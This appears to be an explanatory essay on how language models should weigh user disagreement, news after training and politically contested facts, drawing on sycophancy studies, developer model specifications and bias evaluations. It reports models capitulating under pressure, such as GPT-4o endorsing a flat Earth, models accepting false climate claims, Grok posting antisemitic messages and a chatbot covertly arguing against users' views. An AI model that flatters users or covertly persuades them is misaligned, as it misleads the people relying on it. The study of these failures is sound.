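Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, and a user disagrees with one of its answers. If their errors are unrelated, the model's credence in its answer should depend on the user's reliability as follows.

| How often the user is right on such questions | Model's credence after the disagreement |
|---|---|
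| 50% | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.08 |

The same user can belong in different rows for different questions. A restaurant owner has probably read far fewer studies of the minimum wage than the model has, but knows much more about what happened to staffing in their own restaurant. A labour economist may know the studies better than the model does. The model can't confirm that a user is a labour economist, but the claim is some evidence, particularly if the user's questions show knowledge that few other people have.

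Political subjects make it harder to identify peers. Elga argued that people on opposite sides of the abortion debate rarely count each other as peers, because each thinks the other is wrong about many connected questions. A model that reasoned this way about the minimum wage could dismiss everyone on one side of the debate. But its views on the connected questions come from the same training as its view on the minimum wage, so they are a poor basis for dismissing those people.

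An objection without a reason can still be good evidence that an answer is wrong if the user objects to wrong answers much more often than to right ones. A user who objected to every answer would provide no information about which were wrong. But suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its user objects to 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones. The user then objects to 6 wrong answers and 4.5 right ones on average, so an answer the user objects to is more likely wrong than right.

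Objections are much less informative when they concern the cause of global warming. Whether someone denies human-caused warming depends heavily on their politics, and the model already has evidence that part of the public denies it. One more user's denial therefore adds almost no new evidence about the climate.

### What the user offers

The model also has to consider what the user's reply contains.

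| What the user offers | Example | What it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| A new argument | "That study counted jobs but not hours" | As much change as the argument justifies, whoever makes it |
| First-hand knowledge | "I cut two shifts at my restaurant after the rise" | Belief about the restaurant, and a small change at most about the state |
| Bare insistence | "You're wrong", repeated | A second look at the answer, then almost no further change |
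| General scepticism | "You only know what your training data told you" | No move towards the user's claim |

A user may raise an argument that the model has already considered. If the model has already allowed for the difference between jobs and hours, it should explain how and keep its credence unchanged. If it overlooked the difference, it should change its answer, even if the user is rude or has no qualifications.

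When a model can't find a flaw in a user's argument, how far it should revise its belief depends on how confident it was. Suppose it misses the flaw in 1 of every 100 bad arguments and never finds a flaw in a good one. An argument it can't fault then has a likelihood ratio of 100. This would reduce a credence of 0.60 to about 0.01, but a credence of 0.9999 only to 0.99. So a model can admit that it can't refute a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5 and still reject the conclusion, because a hidden mistake is far more likely. It can't reject an argument about the minimum wage on the same grounds, because its belief there is much less certain.

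Repeating an objection adds little evidence that the user is right, because users who are wrong also repeat themselves. If 80 per cent of users who are right repeat an objection when the model disagrees, and 70 per cent of users who are wrong do the same, the repetition multiplies the odds that the user is right by about 1.14 (the likelihood ratio). A model that treated each repetition as a new objection would count the same evidence twice.

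A general reminder that training data can be wrong gives a model no reason to prefer the user's claim, because that doubt applies equally to every claim. If a model can't trust its training on the shape of the Earth, it can't trust its training on the arguments for a flat Earth either. A well-calibrated model has also already allowed for such errors in its credence. The origins objection is more specific, because it depends on whether the training text would have been different if the facts had been different.

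### News from after the model's training

Sometimes the user is right because the world has changed since the model was trained. In October 2026, a user could have told a model that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. A model trained earlier that year would have learned that computer scientists had believed the hypothesis for 25 years, and might have corrected the user.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem that asks whether any way of setting n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is some fixed number δ above zero such that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that does better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives its running time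 as roughly

exp(n / √log n).

Since √log n keeps growing, the exponent eventually falls below δn however small δ is. That refutes the hypothesis.

A refutation published after the model's training ended would not appear in its training text, so the absence of one there is not evidence against the user. Suppose the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has refuted the hypothesis since then, and that users are 100 times as likely to report a refutation if there has been one. The user's message then raises the probability to about 9%. That is too low for the model to accept the claim on the user's word, but far too high for it to declare the user mistaken when a search would settle the question.

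A search would have found Lance Fortnow's post "The Exponential Time Refutation", published on 28 October 2026 on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*. Most of the other coverage relies on the same announcement and adds little, but two articles report separate evidence. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a computer had checked a version of the proof in Lean. That version establishes a slightly slower running time, which is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic announced its own refutation.

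The model should then revise whatever depended on the hypothesis. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard to solve, and those arguments no longer work as they stand. Whether P equals NP remains open, because the new algorithm is slower than any polynomial in n. A model without a search tool can't confirm the report, so it can't make these revisions. It can tell the user this, explain that its training ended before October, and work out what would follow if the report is true.

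Models sometimes wrongly deny recent news. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) includes a case in which GPT-4o, trained before the 2024 Nobel Prizes were awarded, denied that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had won one.

A user could also invent a new study showing that the Sun causes global warming. The model should look that up too, but even if the study existed, the model should change its belief much less than it did after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis was an unproved conjecture, which one correct proof can overturn. Many separate measurements support human-caused warming, and a single study would have to explain all of them.

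### Models that give up basic truths

Capitulation means dropping or suspending a well-supported claim when a user pushes back without giving new evidence about it. It is one form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A test that only counts changed answers can't distinguish capitulation from justified correction, because the user may have been right.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) avoided this problem by choosing five claims that a user could only be wrong to deny: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In each conversation, a user asserted the opposite of one of these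 claims. When the model objected, the user applied pressure without offering evidence about the claim itself. The tactics included appealing to friendship and trust, raising general doubts about whether a model can know anything, exploiting the model's earlier concessions, and criticizing its way of arguing.

All eight older models gave way, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough. GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and explained how day and night would work. Some of the newer models resisted those appeals and rejected the user's premises, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But the researchers eventually got every newer model to drop or suspend a claim, mostly through general scepticism and criticism of its arguments, and none of the five claims held up every time.

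The newer models often gave in to general scepticism in stages. A model first agreed that it only reflects its training data, then that this makes its factual claims uncertain, and finally that it shouldn't endorse the claim in question. The last step is the mistake. Sokol and colleagues observed that models gave way when they ran out of rebuttals. That can be reasonable on a contested question, but a model should maintain that 2 + 2 = 4 even when it has no rebuttal.

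This study shows that such conversations exist, but not how common they are. The researchers ran each combination of model and claim five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any run. They also grouped endorsing the falsehood with only suspending judgement, which is a lesser failure. They didn't count replies that the model presented as hypothetical, but a model might have been playing along without saying so. The user was also trying hard to make the model fail, which few real users do.

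#### Philosophical challenges

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, applied similar pressure in a benchmark of 90 questions. Each question states a position and then challenges it with a philosophical argument, for example that nobody can be justified in asserting anything. They tested seven models, one of them at two levels of reasoning. Nemotron 3 Super 120B at least partly dropped 23.3 per cent of the positions, the lowest share, and Ministral 8B, a small model, dropped 86.7 per cent, the highest. Most of these changes were partial, and complete reversals ranged from 1.1 to 12.2 per cent of positions.

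Only 20 of the 90 questions are factual. The rest concern ethics, safety, social norms and the model's description of itself, where a philosophical argument can be a good reason to reconsider. It is also hard to tell whether a model held its position or partly dropped it. Two people who scored the same 30 answers agreed on this only 70 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

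A model that resisted one challenge could still give way to the next. In a longer exchange that added a second argument, Nemotron's position weakened further in 31.6 per cent of cases, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama had given way far more often at first. One of the most effective prompt changes Au and Noronha tried was an instruction to keep to evidence-based positions and to separate a philosophical disagreement from a change in the facts. This resembles the distinction between general scepticism and a new argument.

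### Climate facts under mild pressure

A model can abandon a correct answer simply because a user disagrees. In one experiment for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London launched in November 2026, researchers asked 15 models about climate science and then disputed their correct answers. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, the models answered about 90 per cent of straightforward questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly objected. Every model eventually endorsed a false claim, and some accepted the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

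Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* gives the report's most quoted figure, that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK describes this figure as a share of the cases in which models switched to a wrong answer. On that reading, the models lost somewhat more than a third of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. The figure is easy to misread as a share of all correct answers, but accuracy would then have fallen by about 72 points, and the actual fall was smaller.

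That is still a high rate for questions with well-established answers. But Hindustan Times reports that the researchers used plausible-sounding fabrications as well as bare insistence. A made-up finding looks like new evidence, and a model that can't search can only judge it against what it already knows. When asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim, even the strongest models were right only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A model that often gets this wrong will struggle to tell a good objection from a bad one.

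Training a model to hold its position when a user disagrees would improve its score on a test like this, in which the user is always wrong, but could also make it reject the news about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A model's firmness doesn't show that it is right, since Slocum and colleagues' models defended implanted falsehoods through several rounds of argument. A fair test would include both users who are right and users who are wrong, and would measure separately how often the model gives way to each.

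### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

Users complain both that models cling to their first answers and that they give in when criticized. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found both tendencies in the same models. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right, and let it choose again. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy.

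In half the trials the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". The model changed its choice 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see the first answer and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. When the model received no advice, seeing its first answer made it overconfident by about 21 percentage points. That answer is not new evidence, so it should have had no effect. In a separate, very easy task, the model changed a wrong answer shown as its own 74.5 per cent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

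When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. For example, if a model is 75 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time gives a contrary answer, the model's confidence should fall to about 56 per cent. A fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 27 per cent.

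The model's switching points show the same problem. The model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy, a, is higher than its own confidence, p, because the condition for switching, p(1 − a) < (1 − p)a, simplifies to p < a.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
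| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance. Yet the model usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless it was more than 77 per cent confident.

In a normal conversation the model can see what it wrote earlier, so the two biases have opposite effects. When Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its first answer along with opposing advice, it ended up slightly overconfident on average. Models gave way easily in the climate experiment, but two differences may explain the apparent conflict. The adviser in the latitude experiment spoke only once, while a user who keeps objecting gives the model several chances to overreact. The adviser was also another model, and post-training has taught models to please users, not other models. Kumaran and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

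GPT-4o showed both biases too, but all the models in the experiment are now old, and the experiment measured their confidence from the probabilities of single tokens. A model that reasons before answering might do better. Even so, telling a model to keep its answer whenever its confidence is high wouldn't be enough. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that a model's reported confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

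When a user objects, a developer could have the system ask the model the question again in a new context that includes the user's argument but leaves out the model's earlier answer and any sign of which side the user is on. The model would then be less likely to favor its earlier answer or the user's side. The new answer would still need checking against the original, since hiding the first answer also made Gemma more sensitive to bad advice.

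### "You believe it" and "it is true"

When a user writes "I believe that vaccines cause autism", the model should treat it as nearly certain that the user believes this, but treat the claim itself as no more likely than before. A sycophantic model endorses the claim because the user believes it. Models also make the opposite mistake, and treat a claim's falsehood as a reason to deny that the user believes it.

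Suzgun and colleagues tested for the second mistake with prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarizes the published version, which covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and often corrected the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent.

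A model sometimes needs to report what a person believes even when the belief is false. For example, a model that assists a therapist but can't record a patient's false belief would leave out something the therapist needs for a diagnosis. When a user disagrees with a model, the model also has to know what the user believes before it can work out why they disagree and which evidence might be relevant to them.

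But the result depends heavily on wording. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the test on 10 open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. They measured the gap between each model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones.

| How the user expressed the belief | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that..." | +50 |
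| "I am certain that..." | +49 |
| "I believe that..." | +28 |
| "I seriously doubt that..." | −14 |

When the user wrote "I seriously doubt", models were better at acknowledging the doubt if the claim was false and the doubt therefore justified. This suggests that they were partly judging whether the user was right. Their written reasoning supports this. On false claims, models that checked the facts in their reasoning answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for those that didn't.

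Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check the facts. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. So the models could mostly keep track of a user's beliefs, but tended to answer a different question from the one asked. The original result doesn't necessarily show that they confused belief with fact.

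Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction to stop checking facts could also suppress corrections that users need. In an ordinary conversation, the model can report a user's belief and also correct it. If a user says they believe the Sun is causing global warming and later asks for a summary of their views, the summary should include that belief. If they ask whether it is true, the model should say no and explain how the cooling of the upper atmosphere counts against it.

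## What should a model say when the evidence has not settled the question?

Suppose a model has read the studies of the minimum wage and gives a credence of 0.4 to the claim that a moderate rise noticeably reduces employment. When a user asks about this, the credence doesn't determine the reply. The model could follow any of four policies.

| Policy | What the model might tell the user |
|---|---|
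| State a best estimate | The chance of a noticeable loss of jobs is about 40 per cent |
| Report expert opinion | About as many economists expect noticeable losses as don't |
| Present each side's case | Some economists argue that dearer labour means fewer jobs, and others that employers have been holding wages down |
| Decline | The question is controversial, so the model won't take a position |

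### Four answers to one question

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares nonpartisan estimates for the US Congress, estimated in 2019 that a federal minimum wage of $15 by 2025 would put 1.3 million people out of work, with a two-thirds chance that the figure would be between about zero and 3.7 million. An answer like this helps people make decisions. Suppose a city councillor will support a rise unless noticeable job losses are more likely than not. The councillor would support the rise at a credence of 0.4 in such losses and oppose it at 0.6, but couldn't tell from a list of arguments which credence is closer to the truth.

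The probability a model gives may be less informative than it seems. Smolin and Wilder found that a model can reach different credences from the same evidence in two conversations. A user who reads "40 per cent" can't tell that the next user was given 55. Nobody can check the model's calibration on questions that remain open, either. A range is less misleading than a single figure, but a model can't determine how wide to make it without information about its own reliability on the subject, such as economics.

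Reporting expert opinion avoids this problem, because the user can look up the figures and different models should report the same ones. In 2013 the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked a panel of leading economists whether a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Of the panel, 34 per cent agreed, 32 per cent disagreed, and most of the rest were uncertain.

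A survey of economists covers only the question they were asked. A user who asks about raising one city's minimum wage to $18 this year learns little from what economists thought in 2013 about a national minimum of $9. And if the model has read good studies published since the survey, it withholds them from the user by reporting only the survey.

Presenting each side's case gives the user reasons instead of a verdict. This is especially useful to people who know something the model doesn't. For example, a restaurant owner who has to compete hard for every cook can see that the theory that employers hold wages down fits the local market poorly. The weakness is that the user sees two reasonable paragraphs and has to guess how much evidence supports each. The model also chooses which arguments represent each side, so its judgement affects the answer in ways the user can't see.

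Declining to answer at least adds no error. NewsGuard's audits give this policy some support, since chatbots repeated falsehoods about twice as often after they stopped declining questions about the news. But a user who gets no answer will probably ask someone else, who may know less. If a model declines because it has no employment data for the user's state since the rise, saying so gives the user useful information, unlike declining because the subject is sensitive.

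A model can combine policies. In a few sentences it can give its estimate, say that economists are split, and explain what they disagree about. So the remaining dispute is whether the model's own estimate belongs in the answer.

### False balance and due weight

Presenting each side's case works well when the evidence is roughly even, but otherwise it risks false balance. Journalists have often made this mistake. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that about half gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes.

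Reporting how many experts take each side doesn't fully prevent false balance. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many economists on an expert panel took each side of various questions, and also showed some participants a comment from each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling questions on which the experts largely agreed from questions on which they were divided. A model that mentions a consensus and then gives each side a paragraph could have the same effect.

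Wikipedia's editors handle this problem with a rule called due weight. An article should cover the significant views on its subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, not their popularity among the public or the editors. The policy uses the flat Earth as an example. Wikipedia's article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth because so few people hold it, although the belief has its own article.

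By this rule, an answer about the cause of global warming should be almost entirely about human causes, while an answer about the minimum wage should give substantial space to both main theories. The rule is close to the epistemic criterion for controversy, but it depends on what reliable sources publish rather than on what the evidence permits. That makes it easier to apply, though people can still argue about which sources are reliable.

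Due weight also has drawbacks that matter more for a model than for an encyclopedia. Published sources lag behind the evidence. The day after OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, nearly every reliable source still treated it as probably true. A view can also be prominent because many publications repeat one study, in which case due weight counts the same evidence more than once.

Due weight governs how much space a view gets, not how confident the answer should be. If a user wants a full explanation of the claim that the Sun is causing global warming, a model can write five paragraphs about it and still state plainly that it is false.

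### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document about how their models should behave, and both address disputed questions.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude's confidence should match the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. So if Claude has good grounds to expect fewer job losses than the Congressional Budget Office does, it should say so. Anthropic also rejects answers kept vague to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice".

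On political and social topics, Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should lean towards balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer political opinions, like a professional who deals with the public. When asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints. It should stay factually accurate on sensitive topics and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

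The minimum wage falls under both sets of instructions. A model that followed the passage on calibration would give its estimate of 40 per cent, while one that followed the passage on political topics would describe several perspectives. The constitution allows a model to do both but doesn't require it to. Claude may keep an opinion to itself and still be honest, but it may not give the false impression that it has none.

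OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, separates factual questions from moral ones in its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, it should give context without taking a stance. Where there are several significant views, it should present the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

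That last instruction resembles Wikipedia's due weight, but it uses two standards, acceptance and support, where Wikipedia uses one. A claim can be widely accepted and poorly supported, and OpenAI doesn't settle whose acceptance counts. Denial of human-caused warming would deserve a lot of attention if the standard is acceptance by the public, but very little if it is acceptance by reliable sources. OpenAI also tells the model to avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing perspective exists, which suggests that it means acceptance by reliable sources.

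The examples are less helpful than the principles. One is an approved answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. It lists revenue and fairness on one side, lost investment and capital flight on the other, and concludes that the decision involves balancing them. It gives no indication of how large any of these effects is likely to be, although economists have studied them. A model that copied this pattern for the minimum wage would treat a partly factual question as only a matter of values.

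OpenAI also differs from Anthropic on what a model may claim about itself. OpenAI's model may reply that it has no opinions on affirmative action when asked whether it believes in it. That reply could be inaccurate, given the political lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models. OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about declining, and treats refusal to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda".

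#### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and support for human agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it removed most of the detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of its firmer defaults. Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear.

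This change is smaller than it looks, because objectivity was already a default that users could override only explicitly in the 2025 version. The new version adds guidance on how the model should use what it remembers about a user, which increases the risk that it will tailor its answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. In the approved answer, the model describes the decision as both its supporters and its critics see it, while in the disapproved answer it adopts the critics' view without telling the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* quotes the underlying principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

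Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The Supreme Court example supports this, because describing both reactions to a legal decision is easy. A harder example would have shown how the model should answer a user from one party when the evidence favours the other party's view.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for contested facts because users' questions often assume an answer. For example, "Why does the minimum wage destroy so many jobs?" assumes a large loss. A model that answers with a list of reasons accepts that assumption, even if the list is balanced. The model should first point out that economists dispute whether the loss is large.

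#### xAI's instructions

xAI publishes the instructions that its model Grok receives at the start of a conversation. In July 2025 these told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that month, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims.

Neither instruction is unreasonable if taken literally, since opinion pieces are often biased and evidence can support an unpopular claim. But each guards against only one kind of error. Politically incorrect claims can also be false, and writers outside the media can also be biased. OpenAI's instruction to rely on reliable sources can encourage more trust in the media, so two models that followed their instructions perfectly could give the same newspaper article different weights.

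### Rules for models that the US government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke" AI, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

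The order applies to government purchases, not to the chatbots that companies offer the public. In December 2025 the White House's budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. A company can meet part of the requirement by disclosing its model's instructions and test results, so documents like the Model Spec now also have a legal use.

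The truth-seeking principle would work well for questions about the minimum wage, since it requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. It conflicts with the neutrality principle when the evidence supports one party's position. An accurate answer about the cause of global warming agrees with most Democratic politicians and disagrees with many Republican ones, so an official who judged neutrality by political reactions would call it biased. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is itself a contested judgement.

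Balance can also conflict with the instructions of companies that build products on someone else's model. OpenAI lets a developer make the model argue against affirmative action in its own voice, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. An agency that bought such a product would have to make sure that users could find out about it. Anthropic similarly lets companies switch off balanced answers, for instance in a debate practice app where users know that the arguments are one-sided. OpenAI has set a stricter rule for its own products. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it commits never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

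### How developers measure even-handedness

Developers have reasons to show that their models are neutral. Roytburg (2025) notes in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke" AI.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair request the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and an argument for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether each acknowledged opposing views, and whether each was a refusal.

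| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The top four are too close to rank, and the models ran under different conditions. Claude had its usual instructions, including one to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the score. Using Claude as the grader seems to have mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgements of even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time. The test covered mainly American politics and single replies, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a user argues back.

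The test also doesn't score accuracy, which is a bigger limitation for contested facts. Suppose the evidence clearly favours one side in 20 of 100 pairs. An accurate model will offer weaker evidence for the other side in those 20 and could score as low as 80 per cent, while a model that invents equally strong evidence for both sides could score 100. This is less of a problem when the task is to write a persuasive essay, because nobody expects the model to weigh the evidence. But some of the prompts are requests to evaluate the evidence for a claim, and for those the two replies in a pair should sometimes differ.

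The measure of how often models acknowledge opposing views has a similar weakness, because a higher figure is better only if those views deserved a mention. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46 per cent of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. Anthropic has also trained models to try to answer in a way that identifies them as neither conservative nor liberal. That aim is sensible for opinions, but when the parties disagree about a factual question, an accurate answer can look like one party's position.

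OpenAI published its own evaluation of political bias in its models in October 2025. It used about 500 prompts, some neutral and some emotionally charged, on 100 topics, and had a model grade the answers for five faults: expressing personal political opinions, amplifying the user's political emotions, dismissing the user's viewpoint, covering a topic one-sidedly, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* objects that the company never defines bias, and that the five faults concern the model's behaviour more than the truth of what it tells people.

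The objection is mostly right. One-sided coverage counts as a fault only where several legitimate perspectives exist, so someone must first decide which perspectives are legitimate. That is easy for the minimum wage, but on other questions people may disagree mostly about which perspectives are legitimate. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a broader set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec, whose defaults also cover honesty and factuality.

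Other researchers measure accuracy directly. In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in 2026, researchers asked five chatbots health questions and judged about half of the answers problematic to some degree. They had written the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and the models dated from early 2025. The result shows that those models could be led into giving bad health advice, but it doesn't measure how often current models mislead people who ask ordinary questions. An audit like this also can't measure political lean, because it has no matched questions from opposite sides.

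Researchers could measure a model's accuracy and political lean together by testing it on factual claims that are known to be true or false and that would please one political side if true. Suppose 70 per cent of the claims that would please the left are true, and so are 70 per cent of those that would please the right. A model gives the first group an average credence of 0.75 and the second an average of 0.60. It leans left by 15 percentage points, because it is 5 points too confident about the first group and 10 points too doubtful about the second. A model that was merely cautious would be equally doubtful about both groups.

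### Should a widely used model keep its views to itself?

The strongest reason for a model to keep its estimate to itself is that it talks to so many people. Anthropic argues that Claude could therefore affect society far more than one person could by nudging people towards its own views. Suppose 100 commentators have equal audiences, and their estimates are typically wrong by 30 percentage points in unrelated directions. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average estimate that the public hears is wrong by about 30/√100, or 3 points. If everyone instead asks one model that is wrong by 30 points, the average is wrong by the full 30 points.

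This matters more because models can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. An occasional slant therefore seems to influence people much less than a conversation devoted to changing their minds. But even 1 point could decide a close referendum if the same slant reached every voter.

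In both experiments, the AI was trying to persuade people. They give developers good reason to stop models from campaigning for a view, particularly when the user hasn't asked for one. They are weaker evidence against answering a direct question with an estimate, its uncertainty and the main argument on the other side, because such an answer also gives the user reasons to disagree.

The argument from numbers also applies when a model holds back. A model that gives ten million people a balanced account of whether humans cause global warming misleads all of them in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out there either. The argument therefore supports taking care to be accurate and open about uncertainty, but it doesn't show that holding back is safer.

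Presenting both sides of settled questions can make a model's two-sided answers on open questions less useful. Suppose users ask about 40 politically charged factual questions, and the evidence has settled 10 of them. If the model presents both sides only on the 30 open questions, users can learn that a two-sided answer means the question is open. If it presents both sides on all 40, a quarter of its answers wrongly suggest that the question is open, and users can't tell which ones. This mostly harms people who trust the model and don't know the subject.

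A model should decide what to hold back based on what the user asked. A user who asks whether the minimum wage reduces employment has asked for an estimate, so a norm against unsolicited opinions doesn't apply. But the model has no reason to bring up its view of the policy when the user only wants help with a payroll spreadsheet.

When asked whether to raise the minimum wage, a model can give its estimates of the effects and leave the choice to the user. The Congressional Budget Office did this in its 2019 report, estimating that 1.3 million people would lose their jobs, 17 million would earn more, and 1.3 million would rise out of poverty. Two people can accept all these figures and still vote differently, because one cares more about the lost jobs and the other about the higher pay.

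## How does this differ from the way people form and revise beliefs?

Like language models, people count one study several times, defer to confident speakers and forget where they learned things. But the two differ in at least five ways that could matter for contested facts.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the world | See, act and notice what happens | Read text, and sometimes use tools |
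| Memory for sources | Often forget the source and keep the claim | Usually never had a source label for what they learned in pretraining |
| Motives | Identity, interests and friendships | Habits left by training, and any role set in the prompt |
| Persistence | A change of mind can last for years | A change ends with the conversation unless something stores it |
| Number | Many minds, each with its own mistakes | One model answers a very large number of people |

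Bayes' rule applies to brains and computers alike. A difference between people and language models changes what each should believe only if it changes the evidence they have. A difference in the consequences of their words can also change what each should say or store. Other differences change only which mistakes to expect from each.

### Access to the world

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that people and models differ in kind. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to a judgement that reflects the person's values, and hold that models have only a superficial counterpart to each. For example, a model's counterpart to a person's memory of events is a set of statistical associations between words. In their view, a model has no beliefs to revise, even when its answers are accurate.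 They call the result "epistemia", in which users feel they know something although nobody has weighed the evidence.

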